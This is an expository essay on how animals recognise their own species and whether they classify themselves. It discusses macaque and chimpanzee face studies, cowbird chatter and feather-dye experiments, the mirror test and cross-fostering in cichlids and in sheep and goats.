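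In an earlier experiment, Fujita raised infant rhesus and Japanese monkeys in pairs, some of the same species and some mixed. He tested them repeatedly over their first year or two. He also tested a few infants raised by a foster mother of the other species.

| Infants | Raised with | Pictures they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus | A companion of either species | Rhesus |
| Japanese | A companion of either species | Rhesus |
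| Rhesus | Japanese foster mothers | No clear preference |
| Japanese (one infant) | A rhesus foster mother | Rhesus |

Martin-Malivel and Okada cite the infant rhesus monkeys raised with Japanese monkeys as evidence that monkeys prefer their own species without learning to. They also cite the infant Japanese monkeys raised with rhesus monkeys as evidence that animals come to prefer a foster species. The second point is doubtful, because infant Japanese monkeys preferred rhesus pictures even when their companion was Japanese. Fujita tested an adult Japanese monkey and used a different set of pictures to check whether the rhesus pictures were just better pictures, and the results suggested that they were not.

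Japanese monkeys that grow up normally prefer pictures of their own species, so ordinary social life presumably reverses their early preference. Fujita concluded that the preference for their own species may be genetic in rhesus monkeys and learned in Japanese monkeys. But the rhesus infants with Japanese mothers don't fit this conclusion neatly, because a foster mother should not have affected a preference fixed by genes. Like the lambs and kids in the fostering experiments, these infants may have learned more from a mother than from a companion.

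The Japanese monkey infants preferred to look at rhesus monkeys, even though some of them had grown up with other Japanese monkeys. This is a particular problem for anyone who takes an inborn preference as a sign that an animal knows what it is, because neither the infants' descent nor their company would have led them to think they were rhesus. Something about the look of a rhesus monkey apparently attracts young macaques of both species, and for a rhesus infant this attraction happens to lead to its own kind.

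Sackett raised rhesus monkeys in even greater isolation, where they saw nothing beyond their cages except slides. They preferred pictures of infant rhesus monkeys to other pictures, and they reacted fearfully to pictures of monkeys making threats. No monkey had ever threatened them, so they could not have learned this fear from being attacked. Sackett argued that monkeys have an inborn tendency to respond to particular features of their own species, which is a narrower claim than saying they have an inborn idea of the species as a whole. A monkey could be frightened by a threatening face and attracted to an infant's face without connecting the two, just as Lorenz's mallard responded separately to a duckling's voice and its down.

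An early preference also may not last. According to *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* (2016), infants looked more at the faces of their own species from birth, but later looked more at those of other species. Older infants may have come to like other species better, or they may have looked longer at those faces because they were unfamiliar. Looking time alone doesn't show which, so the species an infant looks at longest isn't necessarily the one it would choose as a companion.

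### Which faces an animal learns to tell apart

Experience also affects how well animals tell individuals within a species apart. Pascalis and Bachevalier's monkeys had lived among people since birth but were still better at telling monkey faces apart than human ones, so the two researchers suspected that exposure wasn't the only influence. Martin-Malivel and Okada looked for the effect of exposure by comparing two groups of four chimpanzees with very different social lives.

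The chimpanzees at the Language Research Center in Atlanta had taken part in language training since they were babies and had met a great many people, whose faces they could see. They lived with only three other chimpanzees and had briefly met perhaps a dozen more. People had also raised the chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre, but in a group of baby chimpanzees, who lived with older chimpanzees from the age of four. The staff they met after that wore masks, face shields and hair nets.

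In the test, a chimpanzee saw a face for three seconds and then used a joystick to pick it out from two faces of the same species. The language-trained chimpanzees did better with human faces than with chimpanzee faces, while the Yerkes chimpanzees did about equally well with both.

The researchers used a computer program to check whether human faces were simply easier to tell apart. It rated the human pictures about as similar to each other as the chimpanzee pictures were. Both groups of chimpanzees made more mistakes on the pairs it rated as more alike, so its ratings were a reasonable guide to difficulty.

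The researchers then blended pairs of faces in steps of 20 per cent, gradually turning one individual into another. The language-trained chimpanzees could more easily tell two neighbouring blends apart if these fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, even though the physical difference was the same. This happened only with human faces. The chimpanzees seem to have learned each new human face as a separate individual and treated each blend as more like one person or the other.

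With four animals in each group, the experiment is too small to show how much exposure matters. It also can't separate the effects of early and later experience, because the language-trained chimpanzees had seen people all their lives. But it shows that a chimpanzee can be better at telling apart the faces of another species than those of its own. Experience seems to matter less for telling species apart, since the Kyoto chimpanzees could sort unfamiliar monkeys almost as well as they sorted people and chimpanzees.

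Being able to tell members of another species apart implies little about an animal's own identity, as research on human babies shows. Martin-Malivel and Okada describe research in which six-month-olds could tell monkey faces apart, but nine-month-olds could do this only with human faces. Babies who saw monkey faces between those ages kept the ability, and there is no reason to suppose that this made them less sure of being human.

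### A password for cowbirds

Unlike chimpanzees and macaques, the brown-headed cowbird, a North American songbird, is normally raised by another species. Females lay their eggs in the nests of more than a hundred other species, which raise the young. Young cowbirds nevertheless join flocks of other cowbirds within weeks of becoming independent. If they learned whom to court from their foster parents, as zebra finches do, a cowbird raised by warblers would court warblers throughout its life.

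Hauber, Russo and Sherman (2001), in *A password for species recognition in a brood-parasitic bird*, proposed that a young cowbird responds without training to one signal that only cowbirds give, and that this signal prompts it to learn other things about the bird that gave it. They called the signal a password. Their candidate was the chatter, a simple call that cowbirds, most often females, use to keep in contact.

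Hauber and colleagues played recordings to young birds to test this. Six-day-old nestlings begged more often in response to chatter than to other bird sounds. Two-month-old birds approached chatter faster than they approached the calls of other species. In the wild, fledglings and adults also approached chatter more often than control sounds.

These results show that cowbirds can tell chatter from other sounds and prefer it. The results don't show that chatter starts further learning, which it must do to be a password rather than just an attractive sound. Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*.

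Inside Science's *Birds Raised by Other Species Use 'Password' to Recognize Their Own Kind* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers took baby cowbirds from their hosts' nests and raised them by hand. When the males were 70 to 80 days old, the researchers began playing them canary songs, followed by either chatter or the coo of a mourning dove. They used canary songs because cowbirds might have an inborn response to cowbird songs. The males that heard chatter began to add canary whistles to their songs. Louder said that the whistles would not have fooled a canary, but that the males sounded as though they were trying to imitate one.

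Female cowbirds don't sing, so the researchers looked at their brains instead. Each female heard two canary songs many times, one always followed by chatter and the other by the dove's coo. They then played her one of the songs and measured the activity of genes that respond to new experiences. The results suggested that the females had learned to recognise only the song followed by chatter. David White, a cowbird researcher who had doubted the password account since Hauber first proposed it, told Inside Science that this work and some of his own had persuaded him.

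Chatter made these cowbirds learn a canary's song as readily as it would presumably have made them learn a cowbird's. It therefore directs a young bird's attention to whatever is nearby, without indicating what its own species is like. In the wild, whatever is nearby is nearly always another cowbird, so a young cowbird can learn from the right models without knowing that they are the right ones.

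The response to chatter may be partly learned. A young cowbird's begging call resembles the chatter, and All About Birds' *If brown headed cowbirds are reared by other species* suggests that the bird may get its first clues about how cowbirds sound by listening to itself. Göth and Hauber propose testing this by raising young birds in a helium-oxygen mixture, which would change how their own calls sound to them. If the birds then preferred a different sort of chatter, they must have been using their own voices as a guide. An experiment with dyed feathers suggests that cowbirds may also use their own plumage.

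### The company young cowbirds find

Chatter can serve as a password only if young cowbirds hear another cowbird give it, and the natural candidate was the mother. Hauber (2002), in *First contact*, suggested that females return to the places where they laid and help their young find other cowbirds. When he played chatter near the nests of eastern phoebes, a common host, the responses suggested that female cowbirds were regularly close to fledgling cowbirds. Hahn and Fleischer (1995), in *DNA fingerprint similarity between female and juvenile brown-headed cowbirds trapped together*, had already found that some of the young birds they caught with adult females were probably those females' offspring.

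Later research makes a mother's help look less important. *Out on their own*, a 2015 study, tracked females and young cowbirds with radio transmitters over three breeding seasons, checking every minute or two which of them were in the forest. In more than half a million checks, it found that the young birds were alone when they left their hosts. Audubon's *Got Beef With Cowbirds?* adds that on some nights young cowbirds leave their foster parents and sleep by themselves. Mothers may still have some influence before the young leave, since the University of Illinois News Bureau reports that females often stay near cowbird nestlings and sometimes call back when they beg.

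The ornithologist Mac Chamberlain then spent three summers catching cowbirds and testing their DNA, expecting to find young birds with their mothers. The New York Times' *How a parasitic bird with no parents learns what species it is* (2025) reports that he found no evidence that the young birds were with their mothers or any other relatives, but they were much more likely to be with adult females than with adult males. The password account would predict this, since females give most of the chatter and any female's chatter should work.

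His sample was small. Vanina Fiorini, who studies another species of cowbird, told the newspaper that catching young birds while they still lived near their hosts' nests would have better ruled out meetings with their mothers. A mother might attract her offspring early on but lose track of it before anyone catches it in a flock.

Young cowbirds might end up together without recognising their own species. In Hauber's laboratory tests, hand-reared juveniles that had never met another cowbird spent more time near a female cowbird than near a bird of a host species. But the host birds were more aggressive towards the juveniles, which may have been choosing the less aggressive bird. Many birds attack cowbirds on sight, so a young cowbird that approached every bird it met and stayed with those that tolerated it would soon end up among cowbirds.

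This can't be the whole explanation, because young cowbirds also respond to recordings and stuffed models, which can't peck them. They approach recordings of chatter, and Göth and Hauber describe an experiment in which hand-raised cowbirds preferred stuffed models of their own species to models of related species at 35 days old, though not at 25. They think several mechanisms may operate at different ages. Chatter could bring a young bird to a flock, the flock's tolerance could keep it there, and it could then learn the flock's songs and displays.

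### What is inborn and what is left to learning

Cowbirds respond to chatter as a password for their own species, but their preferences still depend on the company they keep. In an experiment that All About Birds describes, young cowbirds spent their first winter caged with canaries instead of other cowbirds. By the end of winter, they were singing canary-like songs and courting the canaries.

Zebra finches also start with a preference for their own species' songs that learning can override. Göth and Hauber report that finches that had never heard their own species sing still preferred its songs to those of another species. But females raised by Bengalese finches and exposed to a foster father's singing preferred Bengalese songs, including ones they had never heard.

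A young zebra finch can safely learn from whoever feeds it, but a young cowbird needs to ignore its foster parents and wait until it meets a better model, which the chatter seems to help it do.

Birds that lay eggs in other species' nests don't all recognize their own species in the same way. Indigobirds, African finches that other finches raise, learn from their foster parents. Young males copy the host's song, and a female later prefers males that sing the song of the species that raised her. This leads her to other indigobirds because males from the same kind of nest have learned the same song. Redheads, ducks that often grow up in canvasback nests, also raise some of their own young, so many ducklings can learn what their own species is like from the mother that raises them. This may be why redhead ducklings are so easily misled when an experimenter moves them.

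Great spotted cuckoos, which magpies raise, seem to depend on early contact with other cuckoos to recognize their own species. After leaving the nest, chicks that had grown up alone in places with no adult cuckoos were less likely to join other young cuckoos than chicks that had shared a nest with another cuckoo. Early contact made no such difference to cowbirds in the experiments that Göth and Hauber review.

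Australian brush-turkey chicks grow up without parents or foster parents. The eggs incubate in a mound of rotting leaves, and each chick takes about 40 hours to dig itself out. Whatever first attracts it to other brush-turkeys therefore can't be a memory of a caregiver.

A similar argument may explain the difference between the two macaques. Fujita suggests that an inborn preference for one's own species is useful to monkeys that live near close relatives, since different macaques can interbreed. Rhesus monkeys share parts of their range with other macaques. Japanese monkeys are the only monkeys native to Japan, so a young one can learn what its species looks like from any monkey it meets. This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the results were known and is based on only two species. A stronger test would be to raise infants of several other macaque species in the same way,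 some from places with many related species and some from islands with only one.

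## Whether an animal counts itself as a member of a kind

A self-classification is a representation of oneself as a member of a category that also contains others. To have one, an animal needs some representation of itself, a category, and a link between the two. A new pupil can have the first two without the link. Suppose she hears that the children in Year 3 go home by the side door. She can recognise them by their red badges, and she knows who she is, but nobody has told her that she is in Year 3, so she doesn't know which door to use.

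Species recognition doesn't require that link, since an animal can sort pictures of two species without placing itself in either group.

### Cowbirds with dyed feathers

Young cowbirds grow up among other species, but each could recognise its own kind by comparing other birds' plumage with its own. This is self-referent matching, which the biologist Richard Dawkins called the armpit effect. Hauber, Sherman and Paprika (2000) tested for it in *Self-referent phenotype matching in a brood parasite* by changing the colour of the birds' feathers.

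Researchers took 21 nestlings, none more than ten days old, from the nests of song sparrows and eastern phoebes near Ithaca, New York, and raised them by hand in separate cages, where they could hear other birds but not see them. The researchers used a marker pen to blacken the feathers of 14 birds as they grew. They marked the other seven only on the undersides of their wings, which left their normal streaky colour unchanged. At about two months old, each bird had six trials in a room with two caged adult females, one dyed black and the other dyed only under the wings.

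Over all six trials, the young birds spent an average of 44 per cent of their time near either female with the one that matched their own colour, which was not significantly different from half. But that share rose by 12 percentage points between the first three trials and the last three, a significant change. The young birds also approached the matching female sooner in the later trials. Hauber and colleagues gave more weight to the change than to the overall average, because at first the young birds had no experience of the room or of adult cowbirds.

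These figures imply that the share of this time the birds spent with the matching female rose from roughly 38 per cent to near 50 per cent. On average, they had stopped favouring the other female but had not come to prefer the one that looked like them. Two-thirds of the young birds were black, so this pattern could have arisen if all the young birds found the normal-looking female more attractive at first.

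Comparing the black birds with the normal-looking ones gives better evidence. As the trials went on, black birds of each sex shifted towards the black female more than normal-looking birds of the same sex did. But only seven birds kept their normal colour, so the experiment needs repeating. The sample is too small to confirm the armpit effect in birds, although Audubon reports that the experiment did so.

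A bird could use its plumage in this way without having a concept of itself. A young cowbird sees its own feathers whenever it preens, and young birds can come to prefer whatever they see often, even the walls of a cage. The black birds may simply have become used to black feathers. On a richer interpretation, a cowbird represents the feathers as its own and looks for others like itself.

An experimenter could compare these explanations by leaving some cowbirds their normal colour and hanging black feathers in their cages. If these birds came to like black females as much as the dyed birds did, familiarity would be enough to explain the preference. If a bird's own feathers had more influence than others it saw just as often, the richer interpretation would gain some support. Even then, the bird might remember its own feathers better because it sees them from closer up and feels them as it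 preens.

The same problem arises with smell. Hauber and colleagues cite evidence that female golden hamsters recognise relatives by comparing the relatives' odour with their own, but a hamster's own odour must be among the things most familiar to it.

Some animals may make little use of such comparisons even when they could. Many hosts of cowbirds and other brood parasites throw foreign eggs out of their nests, and they could identify those eggs by comparing them with their own. In American robins, however, Hauber, Kim and colleagues found that this comparison did not predict rejection well (*Self-referent phenotype matching is a poor predictor of egg rejection*).

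### Viki's photograph

Viki, a chimpanzee that Keith and Catherine Hayes raised in their home, learned to sort photographs into a human pile and an animal pile. When somebody added her own photograph to the stack, she put it on the human pile. In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, the psychologist Gordon Gallup calls this an informal experiment and suggests that Viki may have noticed how similar chimpanzees and people are, or may have thought she was human.

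Viki may also have made a mistake when she sorted the photograph. In formal tests that Persson (2008) reviews in *Pictorial Primates*, she had to choose the picture from the rewarded category. She was right on 85 per cent of trials when choosing animals over objects, but on only 67 per cent when choosing men over women. She had clearly learned something about these categories, but she made so many errors that where she put a single photograph is weak evidence.

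Clothing could explain her choice too. ePsych's *MI-61*, a film clip of Viki at two and a half, shows her in a dress and booties. Gallup doesn't say what she was wearing in the snapshot, but if it was a dress, she may have put the picture with others of clothed bodies. Keith Hayes and C. H. Nissen, who reported the formal tests, suspected that she might have used clothes or hair length to tell men from women. The background could also have influenced her, since a snapshot taken in a living room looks more like other family snapshots than like a picture of a horse in a field.

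Viki may instead have sorted the pictures by familiarity or liking. If the people in the snapshots were mostly her family and friends and the animals were mostly strangers, sorting by familiarity would have produced the same piles as separating humans from animals. If she liked people, she could also have put the pictures she liked in one pile and the rest in another. She would then have sorted nearly all the other pictures correctly but still put her own with the humans.

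Gallup's account doesn't mention photographs of any other chimpanzees. If Viki had also put a photograph of an unfamiliar chimpanzee on the human pile, she would probably have been grouping chimpanzees with people, not treating herself as an exception. If she had put it with the animals, that would look more like she had mistaken herself for a human, but clothing and familiarity could still explain why she sorted the two photographs differently.

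Viki's choice is evidence of how she saw herself only if she knew that the photograph showed her. She may have known, since ePsych's *Viki Uses Mirror* presents film of her using a mirror as evidence that she recognised her reflection. But a reflection, unlike a photograph, moves when she moves, so she may have recognised herself in a mirror without recognising herself in a photograph.

Persson describes a baby chimpanzee, Christine, whose response was the opposite of Viki's. When her keeper, Hess, showed her pictures of other apes and asked, "Where is Christine?", she pointed to the apes. Anyone who takes Viki's sorting of her photograph as proof that she thought she was human should also accept that Christine knew she was an ape. But Christine's pointing is no better as evidence than Viki's sorting. She may have learned to use her name for any picture of an ape, or have responded to unintended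 cues from Hess, who gave few details and no statistics.

### Washoe and the "black bugs"

Gallup reports that Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language, called other chimpanzees "black bugs" when she first met them. He suggests that an animal that has seen itself only from another species' point of view may form a distorted idea of itself.

*Chimpanzees' Use of Sign Language*, a chapter in *The Great Ape Project* (1993) by people who worked with Washoe, describes the scene in more detail. She was five and had just moved to a primate institute in Oklahoma, where she woke from sedation in a cage. Chimpanzees in the neighbouring cages banged and screamed at her. When a human friend signed to ask her what they were, she called them "black cats" and "black bugs".

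The chapter treats these signs as evidence of contempt because Washoe used to chase cats out of her garden and flick bugs away. But they may have been descriptions. If she had no sign for chimpanzees, she may have combined the nearest signs she knew, as someone who had never seen a tapir might call it a pig with a trunk. She was also groggy and surrounded by large, noisy strangers, so an insult would have been understandable whether or not she considered herself a chimpanzee.

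On any of these interpretations, Washoe was classifying the other chimpanzees. Calling them bugs implies that she considered herself human only if she had already put herself in a different category from theirs, and there is no report that anyone asked her whether she had.

The friend who asked Washoe the question knew her well and also had to interpret her answer. Persson describes a more careful test from about a year earlier, in which Washoe named new photographs under blind conditions and was right roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Her signs could be reliable, but there was no comparable check on what she signed that day in Oklahoma.

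The chapter also presents the institute's chimpanzees as the first Washoe had met. But according to Friends of Washoe's *September, 1965*, she was born in West Africa and was ten months old when Allen and Beatrix Gardner chose her for their language project. She had presumably spent some of those months with her mother, so her early upbringing was not purely human.

According to the chapter, Washoe soon accepted the other chimpanzees "and herself as one of them". She mothered the young ones and defended those that others picked on. When a new arrival fell into a moat, she jumped an electric fence and pulled it out. This behavior is good evidence that she had come to care about chimpanzees, but it doesn't show that she counted herself as one, since a person might also rescue a drowning dog.

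Chimpanzees raised by people have more trouble mating than chimpanzees raised in isolation, and Gallup suggests that this may be because they think they are human. But a chimpanzee that had learned to court people would have the same trouble even if it did not think it was human.

### What a mirror adds

Gallup devised the best-known test of whether an animal recognises itself. He gave young wild-born chimpanzees a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they threatened their reflections and called to them as they would to another chimpanzee. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth.

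Gallup then anaesthetised each chimpanzee and used a dye it couldn't smell or feel to paint red marks on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. The chimpanzees touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror present as without it. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the marks and treated the reflection as another animal.

A chimpanzee that touches the mark on its own brow, and not the one in the mirror, has connected the reflection with its own body. The mark test is therefore much better evidence that an animal represents itself than the cowbirds' colour preference is, though how much the test implies is disputed. Parron (2018), in *Pictorial Competence in Primates*, discusses the alternative view that, to pass, an animal needs only to distinguish its body from other objects, without being self-aware in any fuller sense.

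On either view, the test doesn't require an animal to place itself in a category. A chimpanzee that believed it was human would presumably touch the mark just as readily as one that believed it was a chimpanzee. Gallup notes that many home-raised chimpanzees show signs of recognising themselves but avoid their own species. Their recognising themselves in a mirror doesn't reveal what kind of animal they take themselves to be.

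Gallup thinks that an animal's view of itself depends on its company. He and his colleagues found that chimpanzees raised in isolation failed the mark test. They later took three other isolated chimpanzees and put two of them together for three months. Those two began to show signs of recognising themselves, while the third, kept alone, didn't. Gallup connects this with Charles Cooley and George Herbert Mead's theory that people form an idea of themselves by seeing themselves as others see them.

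If the theory is right, a chimpanzee that only people had ever looked at might well form an odd idea of itself. But Gallup allows for simpler explanations of the isolated animals' failure, including poor learning. Three animals is also a very small sample, and company of any kind may have helped the two that improved by making them calmer or more curious.

Familiarity with mirrors matters for interpreting other tests. A chimpanzee can see its own hands, but it needs a mirror or something similar to learn what its face looks like. Without that experience, it would have no reason to treat a photograph of its own face differently from one of a stranger.

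### A better test

*Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* investigates whether apes can match pictures of animals by biological group. A test of self-classification would have to go further and require the animal to apply the category to itself. The animal should also have nothing to gain from choosing the species it likes better.

Suppose a chimpanzee raised by people sits in front of a screen with a food tray on either side. When a human face appears, a grape drops into the left tray a few seconds later. When a chimpanzee's face appears, the grape drops into the right tray. The chimpanzee gets the grape either way, so it gains nothing by favouring one species, but it can save time by waiting at the correct tray. Other chimpanzees learn the rule with the sides reversed.

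The choice of pictures matters a great deal:

- Each picture appears only once. Viki could remember the correct choices for ten pairs of objects at the same time, so an ape might memorise pictures that came back.
- Each picture shows only a face on a plain grey background, which removes clothes and furniture. Washoe's teachers had to use plain backgrounds because she sometimes named what was behind the object they meant.
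- Half the faces of each species belong to individuals the chimpanzee knows and half to strangers, so familiarity doesn't predict where the grape will fall.
- The faces of both species appear at the same angles and sizes. In one experiment that Persson reviews, five chimpanzees all judged a particular gorilla and chimpanzee to be "the same", apparently because they were sitting in similar poses.

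Once the chimpanzee can do this with new faces, the screen goes blank. The chimpanzee then watches people and other chimpanzees step onto a platform, one at a time, and the grape drops according to the same rule. Next, it steps onto the platform itself for the first time, with no keeper in sight to cue it. The experimenter records which tray it turns to before any food appears. On these trials a grape then drops into both trays, so the chimpanzee can't learn from the result which answer the experimenter expects.

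Liking could still affect the choice indirectly. A chimpanzee that is fond of people might be drawn to the left tray because it has always been paired with human faces. The platform should therefore be empty on some trials. If the chimpanzee still goes left, it probably just likes that tray.

A chimpanzee that chose at random might have no view of what kind of animal it is, or might not have realised that the rule applied to it. A second version of the test could help separate these explanations. Individuals with a blue mark on their foreheads would get the grape on the left, and those with a yellow mark would get it on the right. The experimenter would mark the chimpanzee under anaesthetic, let it see itself in a mirror and take the mirror away. If it then chose the tray for the colour of its mark, and switched when the mark changed, it could evidently put itself in a category. A random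 choice in the species test would then be stronger evidence that it had no view of what kind of animal it is.

In the species test, choosing the humans' tray would be stronger evidence of how a chimpanzee classifies itself than choosing the chimpanzees' tray. A chimpanzee that chose the chimpanzees' tray might only be matching its own hairy arms to the hairy bodies it had watched on the platform, much as a cowbird may match black feathers to black feathers. Resemblance couldn't explain a choice of the humans' tray. If several chimpanzees raised by people made that choice, and chimpanzees raised by their mothers did not, that would be the first good evidence that some animals think they are human.

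### Two imaginary chimpanzees

A chimpanzee might run to her keeper when frightened, spend her days with people, court men and pick fights with women, so that everyone who knows her says she thinks she is human. She might still wait at the chimpanzees' tray each of the several times she takes the test. These behaviors would not contradict each other, just as a man may live abroad from childhood, marry and make all his friends and enemies there, and still count himself a foreigner.

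A second hypothetical chimpanzee, also raised by people, has lived in a zoo colony for years. He seeks out an older female chimpanzee for comfort, grooms and plays with other chimpanzees, mates with them and fights them for rank. In the test, he waits at the humans' tray, although his keepers say he has finally learned that he is a chimpanzee.

Someone who had watched only the two animals' social lives would have been wrong about how each saw itself. Their social preferences may have influenced how they came to see themselves, or their view of themselves may have influenced some of those preferences, but neither can be inferred from the other.

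Self-classification could still affect what the two chimpanzees do. Suppose both see other chimpanzees fall ill after eating a new kind of berry, while people eat it safely. If they predict what will happen to themselves from what happens to those they count as their own kind, the first chimpanzee will avoid the berries and the second will eat them.

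## How far the choices depend on one another

An animal could use one learned picture of a certain kind of animal to choose its companions, mates and opponents, even if it had no view of its own species. People who say that a hand-reared animal thinks it is human usually expect its choices to be linked in this way, so that if it courts people, it also prefers their company and picks fights with them. When the neuroscientist Keith Kendrick and his colleagues had ewes raise goat kids, the goats, according to Scientific American's *Newborns Can Bond to a "Mother" from a Different Species*, "grew up thinking they were sheep". Such a belief ought to affect all the goats' social behaviour.

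The argument against a single picture has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one representation of "my kind" steered all of an animal's social choices, a change in who raised the animal would shift all those choices together.
2. Rearing sometimes shifts one choice and leaves another where it was.
3. Therefore no single representation steers all the choices.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to doubt. A representation might influence one choice strongly and another weakly, and an experiment can easily miss a shift that took place. Even if the conclusion is true, a representation could still influence two of the four choices, and an animal could have a view of its own species that has little effect on any of them.

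### What a dissociation can show

A single dissociation is a finding that a rearing treatment changes one preference but not another. A double dissociation adds a second treatment that changes the second preference but not the first.

The difference matters because a single dissociation has a mundane explanation. Suppose Ann and Ben share a house, and when a visitor rings the bell, only Ann comes to the door. They may have been listening for the same thing, and Ben may just be harder of hearing. Now suppose Ann comes for the bell but not for a knock, and Ben does the reverse. Poor hearing alone can't explain this, because one of them is responding to the quieter sound and should therefore hear the louder one too.

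The same reasoning applies to rearing. Suppose a foster mother and foster siblings both shift a single representation towards their species, and each choice changes once the shift is large enough. If a foster mother changes whom an animal courts but foster siblings don't, her effect must be stronger than theirs. If foster siblings change whom it fights but a foster mother doesn't, their effect must be stronger than hers. A single representation in one animal can't produce both results, because each effect would have to be stronger than the other.

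### Cichlids with a foreign mother or foreign siblings

Verzijden, Korthof and ten Cate (2008), in *Females learn from mothers and males learn from others*, came close to this design with *Mbipia mbipi* and *Mbipia lutea*, two species of cichlid fish that live among rocks in Lake Victoria. Breeding males are black in *M. mbipi* and yellow in *M. lutea*. Only the mother raises the young. She carries the eggs in her mouth for three to four weeks, then guards the young for up to three more weeks, taking them back into her mouth when danger approaches.

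The researchers swapped all or only some of the eggs between brooding females, so they could change the mother's species and the siblings' species separately.

| Mother | Siblings | What the researchers did | Females tested | Males tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own species | Own species | Swapped whole clutches within a species | 4 | 11 |
| Own species | Other species | Left three to six eggs with their mother and replaced the rest | 3 | 4 |
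| Other species | Own species | Swapped whole clutches between species | 5 | 8 |
| Other species | Other species | Moved three to six eggs into a clutch of the other species | 8 | 8 |

After the mother stopped caring for them, the young stayed together until they were sexually mature, at about eight months. Wild broods may separate much earlier, but the researchers wanted to give the siblings every chance to have an effect. In the mixed broods, the other species outnumbered the fish of interest by about eight to one.

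To test a female, the researchers waited until she was ready to lay, then put her in a tank with a male of each species, one at either end. She could swim through the grids between compartments, but the males were too big to follow. A courting male shows the female his flank, shakes his body (a "quiver"), and then swims towards the centre of his territory. For each male, the researchers calculated the proportion of his displays after which the female approached. They then subtracted the proportion for the other species from the proportion for her own. A female that approached after six of ten quivers from her own species and two of ten from the other would score 0.4. Because the score uses proportions, a male could not raise it just by displaying more.

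The females preferred males of the species that had mothered them. For quivers, the mother's species had an F value of 29.63, while the siblings' species had an F value of 0.80. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and tends to be near 1 when a treatment has no effect. Some of these females had grown up with males of a species other than their mother's until those males developed their breeding colours, but this made no detectable difference to which males the females approached.

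The males had a different test, in which each first spent two days settling into a tank. A small male of another genus, kept behind a clear sheet at one end, encouraged him to defend his space. The researchers then lowered in a male of each species, in separate transparent cylinders, and watched for 20 minutes after the fighting started. They counted head-on displays, bites at the plastic, side-on displays and quivers, which cichlids use in fights as well as courtship.

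Males that had grown up with their own species directed more of their aggression at the intruder of their own species than males that had grown up with siblings of another species. For head-on displays and bites, the chi-squared value was 13.17 for the siblings' species and 0.07 for the mother's species. A value above about 3.8 would come up by chance less than one time in 20. Side-on displays and the time spent with each intruder led to the same conclusion.

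The males' test detected an effect of the siblings but not of the mother, and the females' test detected an effect of the mother but not of the siblings. So neither test was simply too poor to detect any effect.

The experiment can't show when or how the males learned which fish to fight. They may have remembered what their siblings looked or smelled like. They may also have fought with their brothers throughout adolescence and kept fighting the kind of fish they were used to.

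### Two choices or two sexes?

This double dissociation has a gap because the researchers tested females only on mates and males only on rivals. No fish made both choices, so the results don't exclude the possibility that each cichlid uses a single image of its own kind for both. Females might learn that image from their mothers and males from their siblings.

Males and females may not learn alike, and *Interspecific forced copulations generate most hybrids in broadly sympatric ducks* criticizes reviews of sexual imprinting for usually assuming that they do. The cichlid groups were also small. Verzijden and colleagues had to combine the two species in their analysis, and all the fish with their own mother and foreign siblings were *M. lutea*. They could compare the groups, but they had too few fish to establish whether any one group had a preference.

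In a related experiment, Verzijden (2008), *Early learning and speciation*, tested the same males on both choices. The experiment used another pair of cross-fostered Lake Victoria cichlids, *Pundamilia pundamilia* (blue males) and *Pundamilia nyererei* (red males). This time whole broods changed mothers, so every fish grew up with siblings of its own species. Each male first fought a pair of intruders twice and later had two chances to court a pair of females.

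Being raised by a foster mother of the other species had no detectable effect on which fish the males fought or courted, so the mother's species seems to have little influence on either choice in male cichlids. Females from the same cross-fostering programme, however, preferred males of their foster mother's species. At least part of the contrast in *Mbipia* is therefore probably a difference between the sexes, which makes that experiment weaker evidence that the choices of mate and rival depend on separate representations.

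The *Pundamilia* males treated the two choices differently, though. Males of both species aimed nearly three-quarters of their head-on displays and bites at intruders of their own species. In courtship, red males directed 63 per cent of their displays at females of their own species, while blue males directed only 48 per cent at theirs. Blue males could evidently tell the males of the two species apart, yet they courted both kinds of female about equally. They may have been unable to tell the females apart, since female cichlids are much drabber than males. They may also have known the difference and not cared, because a male that will never look after the young loses little by courting the wrong female.

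Verzijden also checked whether the males that were choosiest about opponents were choosiest about mates. If one picture guided both choices, the two preferences should be related. Among 33 males they were not significantly related, and neither explained more than 8 per cent of the variation in the other. But all these males had siblings of their own species, so their pictures may have differed too little to produce a correlation. Their behaviour also changed with practice, and they concentrated more on their own species in the second fight than in the first.

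Older work that Verzijden summarises is harder to reconcile with a single picture of "my kind", which ought to cover both sexes. Crapon de Caprona (1982) raised an African cichlid, *Astatotilapia burtoni*, either with siblings of its own species or with those of a Central American one. Both sexes learned from their siblings which males to respond to, but their recognition of females did not depend on their siblings. Verzijden adds that the females in this experiment were mostly aggressive towards males and hardly courted them, so what they learned about males probably concerns rivals more than mates.

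The obvious next experiment is to raise male *Mbipia* in the same four ways and test each male with females as well as with intruders. If courtship also depended on the siblings, a single picture would remain a reasonable explanation of male behaviour. If it depended on the mother, or on neither, the same fish would be choosing mates and rivals on different bases.

### Lambs with goat mothers and kids with sheep mothers

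The sheep and goat experiments followed more than one choice in the same animals. Goats mothered 21 newborn lambs and ewes mothered 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. In a public lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, Kendrick (2002) explained that he and John Skinner of the University of Pretoria decided against isolating the fostered young with their foster mothers. The young had constant access to adults and juveniles of their own species. Some grew up with a sibling of their own species and others with a sibling of the foster species. The controls were lambs and kids raised by their own mothers in the same mixed company.

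At maturity, each animal could choose every day between tethered male and female sheep and goats. Males raised by the other species almost always chose the foster species for both company and mating. The control animals had been among both species since birth but chose only their own, so living alongside another species was not enough to make an animal prefer it. A male's preference for the foster species was also no weaker if he had a sibling of his own species and no stronger if he had one of the foster species. The lambs and kids that Price and Tomlinson raised in mixed pairs did learn from a pen-mate, but they had no mother to learn from.

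The researchers also showed the animals photographs of faces. Goats raised by sheep preferred sheep faces and sheep raised by goats preferred goat faces, as strongly as they did with live animals. Differences in liveliness cannot explain these preferences, because the photographs did not move. They were a possible explanation in Price and Tomlinson's pasture, where the goats in the enclosures were much livelier than the sheep.

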